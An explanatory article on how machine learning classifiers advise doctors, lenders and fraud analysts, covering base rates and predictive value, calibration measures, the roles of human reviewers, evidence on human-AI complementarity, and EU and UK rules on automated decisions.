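# Machine learning classifiers that advise human decision-makers in medicine, credit and fraud detection

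## Scores, thresholds and the roles a person can take

A machine learning classifier is a model that assigns a case to a class, such as fraud or not fraud, after training on past cases whose class is known. Classifiers help hospitals find patients who may have a disease, lenders find applicants who may not repay, and payment firms find transactions that may be fraudulent. Often the classifier only advises. It gives the case a number, and a doctor, loan officer or fraud analyst decides what to do. Much of the vocabulary for this arrangement comes from medical testing, and a single card payment can illustrate most of it.

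### From a payment to an action

When a customer pays by card, the payment firm knows the amount, the time, the merchant, the country and how the card has been used over the past few months. These facts, written as numbers, are the features of the case. The classifier combines them into one number, the score. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and a higher score means a more suspicious payment.

A score has no effect until someone decides what action should follow from it. The simplest rule is a threshold. For example, a firm might hold every payment that scores 0.8 or more and let the rest through. A held payment that goes to an analyst is an alert. The firm chooses the threshold and can change it without changing the model. The same classifier would produce more alerts at a threshold of 0.5 and fewer at 0.95.

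A system can also use two thresholds, as Muric and Minton (2026) describe in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. The system decides every case below the lower threshold one way and every case above the upper threshold the other way, and a person sees only the cases in between. A payment system, for example, would let payments with low scores through, block those with high scores and send the rest to an analyst.

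### Why an accurate model can send mostly false alarms

A "positive" case is one that belongs to the class the firm or hospital is looking for, even if that class is unwelcome, such as fraud or cancer. In fraud detection, a true positive is a fraudulent payment that the classifier flags, and a false positive is a legitimate payment that it flags. A false negative is a fraudulent payment that it misses, and a true negative is a legitimate payment that it doesn't flag.

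Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. The classifier catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 honest payments, or 999.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Honest | 999 (false positives) | 98,901 (true negatives) | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag, here 98,901 out of 99,900, or 99%. The base rate, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of all cases that are positive, here 0.1%. Positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision, is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 90 out of 1,089, or 8.3%.

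The analyst who works through the alerts finds an honest customer about eleven times out of twelve. The engineer who built the model can still truthfully report that it classifies 99% of payments correctly, because almost all of those are the 98,901 honest payments that the model didn't flag and the analyst never sees. Overall accuracy is close to useless when positives are this rare, because a model that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time and catch no fraud.

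The false alarms outnumber the frauds because honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, and a small fraction of a huge group is still a lot of payments. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above this is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3% again. If 5% of the payments were fraudulent instead of 0.1%, and sensitivity and specificity stayed as they were, the classifier would catch 4,500 frauds and flag 950 honest payments, and 83% of its alerts would be real. The same thing happens to a medical test that moves from a specialist clinic, where many patients have the disease, to screening of the general population, where few do. (In practice sensitivity and specificity can shift between populations too, so the sum is only a first guess.)

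Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If a lower threshold caught 95 of the 100 frauds but flagged 3% of the honest payments, the analysts would have 3,092 alerts to review, nearly three times as many as before, to catch five more frauds. Positive predictive value would fall to about 3%. Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on the error rates, what a missed fraud costs and how many alerts the analysts can review.

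### A score that ranks and a score that states a probability

Some scores only rank cases. A payment scored 0.8 is then more suspicious than one scored 0.6, but it doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being fraudulent. Squaring every score would change 0.8 to 0.64 and 0.6 to 0.36. The first payment's probability of fraud can't be both 0.8 and 0.64, but the order is the same, so a team with time to examine the day's 500 most suspicious payments would examine the same 500.

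A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, give the example of a model that gives a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time. This model is poorly calibrated, but it may still be good at telling wetter days from drier ones. The team also trained a neural network to predict loan repayment and then adjusted its stated probabilities to fit past outcomes. The adjustment cut the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 6.4 percentage points to 0.6, but the share of loans classified correctly barely changed, rising from 80.5% to 80.6%.

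A ranking is enough to decide which cases to review first, but predicting how many mistakes a rule will make requires probabilities. If 1,000 payments each have a true 95% probability of fraud and the firm blocks them all, it should expect to block about 50 legitimate payments. Muric and Minton count expected errors this way, so they have to assume that scores are perfectly calibrated.

People often call the number on the screen a confidence score, but the term is ambiguous. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, defines it in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) as a measure of the certainty or reliability of a prediction. That could mean the probability of the outcome or the probability that the predicted class is right. For a payment with a 3% chance of being fraudulent, one screen might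 show "fraud: 3%" and another "honest: 97% confident". A reader who mistakes one kind of number for the other will badly misjudge the risk of fraud.

### What the person does

"A human reviews it" can describe at least five different jobs.

In the most familiar role, a person decides every case and the model's score is one piece of advice. In 2017, Durham Constabulary in England gave its officers the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, but officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that officers often followed the tool, and argues that a decision is in effect automated when people accept a system's output mainly because a system produced it. Giving a person the formal power to decide is therefore weak evidence that the person actually makes the decision.

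A person may instead decide only the cases that the system passes on, an arrangement known as deferral. EDPS gives the hypothetical example of a welfare office where software handles routine claims and sends a claim to an official when, for instance, income records conflict with what the claimant declared. The analyst has the same role in the two-threshold design for payments. EDPS warns that unless someone has built a mechanism for handing cases over, the system will process even a very uncertain case like any other.

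Another role is independent reading, in which the person and the model each examine the case and somebody combines the two results afterwards. The value lies in having two opinions, so it depends on the person not simply echoing the model. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, test for this by asking whether the person could have formed the same judgement without the system. Their example is breast cancer screening, where software marks likely abnormalities on a mammogram and a radiologist judges from the image and the patient's history. The radiologist could in principle have reached that judgement alone, but may still have been influenced by the software. The surest way to get an independent reading is therefore to have the radiologist record an opinion before the software's marks appear.

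A person can also review the system's decisions on appeal. For example, when an online lender's system refuses a loan and the applicant objects, a loan officer reopens the file. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to such human intervention after certain automated decisions. But the officer sees only cases where applicants think the system refused them wrongly and take the trouble to object. Nobody appeals against a loan that the lender should have refused, and fraudsters don't report payments that the system failed to stop, so appeals can correct false positives but do almost nothing about false negatives.

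Finally, a person can supervise the system without seeing each case. A bank's risk manager might read a weekly report on error rates, change the threshold, or order the engineers to retrain the model. As Baum and Laux point out, periodic review of this kind changes the system's future behaviour but not the decisions already made, so it usually comes too late for the customer whose case revealed the problem. EDPS suggests that auditors sample the decision logs, for instance 10% of them, and include both positive and negative outcomes. In the payments example, a random 10% of the log would contain, on average, one of the ten missed frauds, among nearly 9,900 payments that the classifier had passed. Auditors will therefore learn whether the logs are in order long before they learn how many frauds the model misses. EDPS also wants operators who supervise a system to have the authority to halt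 all of it when they suspect a general fault, a power that the analyst working through alerts may not have.

One person can hold two of these roles at once. A fraud analyst who decides on alerts may also be expected to notice when the alerts get worse. Baum and Laux regard this as a conflict and recommend a separate overseer at a higher level, because the analyst would otherwise be overseeing a process that includes their own work.

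### "Human in the loop"

These arrangements are usually called "human in the loop", which is a poor name. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the image of the loop to early work on remotely controlled machines, where sensors sent information to a controller, instructions went back to the motors, and a person could be part of that circuit. A loan decision has no such circuit. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the phrase now mostly reassures people without describing what the person does.

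*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human is there to prevent harm. In autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's responses are used to train the model further. Someone who labels old transactions so that engineers can improve a fraud model is in the loop in the machine learning sense, but may never decide a live case.

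*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Baum and Laux separate the first two more sharply, by what happens if the person does nothing. An analyst who must release a held payment before it can go out is in the loop, while an analyst who has ten minutes to stop a payment before it goes out automatically is on the loop. The two screens might look almost identical, but if the analyst is too busy to act, the payment stays held in the first case and goes out in the second.

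By that test, the person who decides every case is in the loop, and so is the independent reader if the result has to wait for their reading. The person who receives only deferred cases is in the loop only for those cases. People who handle appeals or general supervision are not in the loop, because the system's decision stands unless somebody intervenes.

Other sources define "human in the loop" differently. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use the phrase for anyone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. This includes some people whom others would place "on" the loop, and arguably a reviewer who hears a challenge before the decision takes effect. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* also applies the phrase to the GDPR's right to human intervention. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*,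 Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) nearly reverse the usage. They reserve "human in the loop" for systems, such as those for fraud detection, in which the AI drives the decision and people correct or confirm it. They describe a physician who chooses a treatment plan from a model's suggestions as working with "AI in the loop", whereas Baum and Laux would consider a doctor who decides every case with a model's advice a textbook human in the loop.

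None of these definitions guarantees that the person affects the decision. Crootof and colleagues deliberately count an official who approves whatever the algorithm produces as a human in the loop, because laws often put people in that position without making sure that they can do the job. Under data protection law, however, that official's decisions can count as solely automated. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, calls a decision solely automated when it has no meaningful human involvement. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator, cites EU guidelines under which a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's output and has no actual influence on the result.

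## Why the final decision is usually left to a person

People usually give one or more of five reasons for leaving the final decision to a person. The person may have information that the model lacks, may be able to weigh consequences and values that the model's score leaves out, and may notice that a case is unlike those in the model's training data. Someone also has to answer for the decision and hear appeals, and the law may require a human decision-maker. Experiments can test whether having more information or noticing unusual cases leads people to make better decisions. Accountability and legal requirements could justify keeping a person even where the model alone would make fewer mistakes.

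### Facts that the model was not given

A classifier can use only the features its builders recorded. A loan officer may learn on the phone that an applicant's income fell last year because she was on parental leave, and that she has since gone back to work. A doctor can see that a patient looks much sicker than the blood results suggest. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) add in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that people learn quickly from a few examples and can draw on experience that nobody has turned into data.

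The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula correctly predicts that a professor will go to the cinema each week. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But people can start to see such exceptions too often, and override a good formula for bad reasons.

Whether a person improves on a model's accuracy depends on how often their overrides are right. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 cases correctly and a person overrides it in 100. If 60 of the overrides are right, the person corrects 60 errors and introduces 40, so the total rises to 820. If only 40 are right, it falls to 780. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general rule for yes-or-no questions. When the model is more accurate than the person, and the person overrides it only where their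 own judgement differs, the pair beats the model exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. This is hard to achieve. If a model is right 95% of the time, someone who overrides it at random will be wrong 95% of the time. The person has to find the small group of cases in which the model is more likely to be wrong than right.

Campagner and colleagues then looked at seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and made a final diagnosis. Two studies used a real AI system and five used a simulated one. The last column of the table, calculated from their published counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they kept a first answer that the AI disagreed with.

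| Task | Clinician's first answer correct | AI correct | Final answer correct | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Spinal X-rays (real AI) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
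| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions (real AI) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

The final answers beat both the clinicians' first answers and the AI in only three of the seven studies. In all three, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the other four, the clinicians lost accuracy mainly by rejecting correct advice. Campagner and colleagues describe these four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. That doesn't seem to fit their own counts, in which the clinicians kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements.

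These studies don't really test Meehl's case, because the clinicians judged from scans, traces and video clips and could not examine or question the patient. A fair test would give the person information that the model lacks. Lenders can also add missing information to the model, for example by recording parental leave if it explains many drops in income. The argument for a human decision-maker is therefore strongest for facts that matter a lot but are too rare or too varied to record.

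### Costs and values that the score leaves out

A good decision depends on more than a probability. A model may give two patients the same 10% chance of cancer, but one wants a biopsy at once and the other, who is frail and takes blood thinners, would rather wait. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* makes the general point that AI has no values of its own, and assigns ethical judgement to the human members of a team.

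This is a good argument for letting people decide what matters, but they don't have to decide it separately for each case. A payment firm's managers can decide once how many honest customers they are willing to inconvenience to stop one fraud, and software can apply the resulting threshold to every payment. A hospital can't do the same with the biopsy, because the right choice depends on the patient's wishes, which someone has to ask about.

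Discretion can also make decisions inconsistent, since two loan officers with different values may treat identical applicants differently. Leitão and colleagues point out that people can be prejudiced too, especially when they can see information that correlates with a characteristic such as ethnicity. A fixed threshold can also be unfair, but it is the same for everyone and an auditor can examine it.

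The harm done by each kind of error also matters when judging overrides, because the test of being right more than half the time counts all errors equally. In the earlier payments example, an analyst who cleared every alert without reading it would be right 92% of the time but catch no fraud.

### Cases unlike the training data

A fraud model may give a new scam a low risk score because nothing like it appeared in the training data. An analyst who has heard three customers describe the same fake delivery message may recognise the scam when a fourth customer reports it. Fraudsters also change their methods in response to detection, as Leitão and colleagues note, so new scams keep appearing.

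There is little evidence that people cope better than classifiers with cases unlike the training data. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the difficulty of supervising AI, cites a three-task experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) in which people working with an AI did not outperform the AI alone on such cases. The participants were online workers with no special expertise, so an experienced fraud analyst might do better.

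However, a person can catch an unfamiliar case only if it reaches them. In the online shops that Leitão and colleagues describe, a model handles most purchases and analysts see only a small share, for example 5%, usually those the model is least confident about. If the model confidently classifies a new scam as legitimate, the payment goes through without an analyst seeing it.

### Whether a person and a model together do better

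A person's knowledge, values and alertness suggest that a person and a model should make better decisions together than either would alone. This is called complementarity, or synergy, and many people in medicine assume it is normal. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, for example, claims that studies often show clinicians with AI outperforming either clinicians or AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested the assumption in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They found 106 experiments, in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. These experiments provided 370 comparisons between the combination and whichever of the two did better alone. Each comparison gives an effect size, Hedges' g, which is the difference in average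 performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

On average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with g = −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It did better than people alone, with g = 0.64. So AI usually helped people, but whoever ran the task would on average have done better still by picking the stronger of the two and leaving the other out. (The standard is slightly harsh, because the better score in a small experiment is sometimes better by luck.)

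The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on each task. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was lower than the AI's own score. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves rather than the AI.

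Decisions among fixed options, the kind classifiers support, showed a loss (g = −0.27), while tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed an apparent gain (g = 0.19). That gain came from only 34 effect sizes and could have been due to chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

The results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers. *Confirmation bias* also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular clinic or bank, but it does show that pairing a competent person with a competent model doesn't automatically improve decisions.

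Later syntheses mostly found the same pattern. In the same team's automated update, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Without outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20. The update covers only generative AI and excludes simple classifiers, so it shows that the pattern extends to newer systems but provides no evidence about credit scores. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human checks on their work were small.

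HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a post on a health information forum, reproduces the abstract of an analysis of 52 clinical studies. In these studies, AI often improved clinicians' performance, especially that of junior clinicians, but clinicians using AI rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they first recorded their own judgement. This seems to count against having clinicians judge the case before they see the output. However, the larger gain may arise because clinicians who see the output at once follow it more often. That would raise accuracy whenever the AI is the better of the two, but it would also remove the second opinion.

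Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same 74 studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, and their results are the most serious challenge to the discouraging average. A typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. In the 10 studies that did give feedback, the person and the AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and in the rest they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), although neither figure clearly differed from zero. Where people got explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse (g = −0.31). Where they got both, it appeared to do better (g = 0.3), but the uncertainty was wide and included zero.

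No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because people can't learn when to trust a model if they never find out when it was wrong. If it does, complementarity will probably be harder to achieve for loan officers, who may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, than for people who learn the outcome the same day.

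Combining the judgements of a person and an AI by a fixed rule can also improve decisions, without asking the person to weigh the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues describe the gains from this method as well documented. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several people and several AIs gave the most reliable diagnoses, because people and AIs tended to make different mistakes. That study used written case descriptions, and few clinics could ask several doctors about each patient.

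*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) asks why a person should be involved at all, ethics and law aside, if the AI is more accurate and people do best by always following it. Researchers often avoid this question. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* pools eight studies in which AI detected 88% of cancers and clinicians 77%, and the AI also raised fewer false alarms. The paper still says that AI is not meant to replace clinicians. There are reasons for caution, since the studies differed widely and lacked formal paired tests, but the accuracy figures don't support keeping the clinician in charge. That has to be justified on other grounds, usually accountability.

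### Someone to answer for the decision

If a hospital removes a healthy organ or a bank wrongly refuses a mortgage, the person harmed can demand an explanation, an apology, compensation or a new decision. Putting a named doctor or loan officer in charge gives them somebody to ask. Unlike a classifier, a human decision-maker can also give evidence at a hearing or lose a licence to practise.

The person who signs off on a decision may have had little control over it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who in a 2019 paper called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the human in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the whole system fails. A fraud analyst who has 30 seconds for each alert and a manager who complains about every delay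 may well be blamed for a failure because the analyst's name is on the decision, even though the firm chose the staffing and the threshold.

Accountability can also rest with an organisation. A bank is liable for its card system whether or not an employee looked at a payment, and a manufacturer can be liable for a medical device. An appeal requires a person to hear it, but not to make the first decision. A loan applicant may be better off if the officer who hears the objection had no part in the refusal and so has no reason to defend it.

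The remaining argument is that people deserve to have a human consider their case when a lot is at stake, even if the result is no more accurate. This is a moral claim, so accuracy figures can't refute it. Researchers could test whether it is easier to get an error corrected when a human makes the decision, but they seldom do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it.

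### What the law requires

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A firm may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

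A lender that relies on the contract exception can therefore refuse an application automatically, as long as it offers a human review afterwards. A lender can also avoid Article 22 by giving an employee a meaningful part in the decision. Describing the score as advice may not be enough, because the EU's Court of Justice held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be the automated decision when a lender relies on it heavily.

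The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a wider package on digital rules. The change would make clear that a firm can use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) makes a similar objection. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed their negotiating position. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament will start once Parliament has agreed its own. Article 22 stays as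 it is until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

The UK has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which limit the general restriction to significant automated decisions that use sensitive data. Firms can automate other significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result, so the human involvement that UK law guarantees mostly comes after the decision.

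Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also says they should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to decide every case, so a supervisor with real power over an automated process might satisfy both.

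Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, but it exempts those that detect financial fraud. A bank could therefore have to meet the full set of high-risk duties for the model that scores loan applicants but not for the one that blocks card payments. The exemption doesn't affect the GDPR, so Article 22 could still apply if a fraud model closed someone's account with no human involved. Many medical classifiers count as high-risk under Annex I instead, which lists laws on regulated products and included those on medical devices when the EU adopted the Act.

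Article 14 doesn't yet bind any of them. In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through its Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties for Annex III systems, including credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish detailed compliance standards.

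If the law requires a person to make the final decision, a bank has to comply, whatever its engineers think of the evidence. But anyone deciding what the law should be has to rely on the other reasons for leaving the decision to a person.

### Decisions that models already make alone

When someone pays by card, the bank has about a second to accept or decline, too little time for an analyst to examine the payment. Software therefore makes nearly all of these decisions, and people handle a small share afterwards or while a payment is on hold. Lenders have also been automating decisions on small consumer loans. Upstart, a US online lending platform, reports that about nine in ten of its loans go through with no human involvement on its side.

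In medicine the best-known example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting them. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) had tested it on 900 patients with diabetes in primary care clinics and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, has argued that the maker of an autonomous diagnostic system should accept liability for its errors.

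In each of these uses, the system answers a narrow question, and an agreed action follows from each answer. Without the system, a careful expert would rarely make the decision. Shoppers would wait at the till, and many people with diabetes would have no eye examination that year. Mistakes are also relatively easy to recover from. A cardholder can confirm the payment on a phone, a rejected borrower can ask for a review or try another lender, and a patient with a false alarm sees a specialist who finds nothing wrong. Missed disease is more serious, which is why the trial and the repeat test matter so much. Somebody can also check the system's performance against customers' fraud reports, loan repayments or specialists' reading of the same eyes, and it is clear which company is responsible.

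### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. MiDAS was largely rule-based, not a classifier trained on past cases. It compared what claimants and employers had reported and, when the records didn't match, sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. Failing to reply could lead to an automatic finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take both from wages and tax refunds.

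Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* (2018) that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency had reviewed about 40,000 fraud findings its computer system made alone and found 85% of them wrong. In 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

Almost all the conditions that make automatic card decisions tolerable were missing. The question was broader than whether two records matched, because fraud requires intent and a mismatch can come from an employer's typing error. A person who asked the claimant what had happened would often have learned what the database lacked. The penalty was severe, and many people learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, too late to correct the error.

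Involving a person was not enough to prevent errors in Michigan. Charette also reports about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong too. Staff may have handled different sorts of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much they helped, but 44% is still a very high error rate.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for some form of it. His first objection is that people can't do the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and seldom recognise the difference. His second is that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can buy a poor algorithm, add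 an official who is supposed to catch its mistakes, and present the result as safe. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the people who chose the algorithm.

Green wants to shift the burden to the institution, not to replace the official with the algorithm. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review that justification before the system went into use.

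Some critics accept his evidence but dispute how much it shows. Crootof and colleagues argue that correcting errors is only one of the jobs a human may have, along with giving reasons, treating people with dignity and slowing a process down. Someone who is poor at catching errors may still be useful as a judge of appeals. The group wants lawmakers to state which job the person has and to design the whole system so that the person can do it.

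Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), also assumes that overseers will fail. He recommends treating them as democracies treat officials, with limited powers, fixed terms, joint decisions and someone else to check their work. His proposal addresses the complaint that a lone reviewer is unreliable. It is less convincing on legitimacy, since an agency could assign committees to oversee a bad algorithm as easily as it could assign one official.

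Green's first objection is also too sweeping if it means that people never improve on a model, because the orthopaedists who read spinal X-rays did. His demand for evidence is still justified, because nobody could have predicted that the X-ray readers would succeed and the knee MRI readers would not. The only way to find out is to measure the staff alone, the model alone and the two together on the same kind of case. Even researchers seldom measure all three. Of the 1,955 comparisons in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update, only 171 included the AI working alone.

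## Turning a score into a probability and a probability into an action

A person or a fixed rule can act sensibly on a classifier's score only if it is clear what the score means. If the score is an accurate probability, the relative harm of false positives and false negatives determines how high it must be to justify acting. Applying that threshold to a score that isn't an accurate probability can lose money or harm patients, even when the classifier ranks cases well.

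### Measuring calibration

For a yes-or-no outcome, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, write perfect calibration, an exact match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, as

P(Y = 1 | score = b) = b

for every score b between 0 and 1. Y is the outcome, with 1 for positive, and the vertical bar means "given that". With a finite number of past cases, nobody can check the match exactly. The usual approach is to group cases with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its outcomes.

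Suppose a lender's model assigns a probability of default to each of 1,000 past loans that were not used to train it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that it assigns only four different values.

| Stated probability of default | Loans | Defaults | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 75 | 15% | 5 points |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 30% | 0 points |
| 60% | 100 | 45 | 45% | 15 points |
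| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |

This reliability table shows that the model understates risk for the safest borrowers and overstates it for the riskiest. A reliability diagram plots the observed rates against the predicted ones, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the cases. Here it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.1 × 20 = 6 percentage points, or 0.06. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies the measure to the probability that the predicted class is right, but it works the same way for the probability of an outcome. The paper also defines maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, which is 20 points here. When scores vary continuously, the result depends on how the analyst draws the groups, and errors in opposite directions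 can cancel out within a group.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a default counts as 1 and a repaid loan as 0. Lower is better, and the score can be calculated without grouping the loans. A loan with a stated risk of 10% adds 0.01 to the total if the borrower repays and 0.81 if the borrower defaults. The squared differences for the 1,000 loans add up to 180, so the Brier score is 0.180.

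### Calibrated and useless

Overall, 280 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted. A model that gave every borrower a 28% risk would have an ECE of zero, but the lender could not use it to decide whom to refuse. Its Brier score would be 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.202, worse than the original model's.

The 28% model lacks discrimination, the ability to give positive cases higher scores than negative ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for the 28% model, 0.71 for the lender's model and 1 for a perfect ranking.

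If the lender replaced the four stated values with the observed rates of 15%, 30%, 45% and 70%, the ECE on these loans would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.173. The AUC would stay at 0.71, because the borrowers would still be ranked in the same order. Recalibration can correct the probabilities without improving how well the model separates good borrowers from bad ones.

### Three ways to recalibrate

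How much correction a score needs depends partly on the type of model. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that naive Bayes models, which treat the features as independent of each other, push probabilities towards 0 and 1. The neural networks they tested were well calibrated, but Guo and colleagues (2017) found that newer, larger networks usually were not, with typical ECEs of 4% to 10%. They suspected that part of the cause was training, which keeps raising a network's confidence even after the network classifies nearly all the training cases correctly. According to *Probability calibration*, a guide from the widely used software library scikit-learn, logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default, while random forests rarely give probabilities near 0 or 1.

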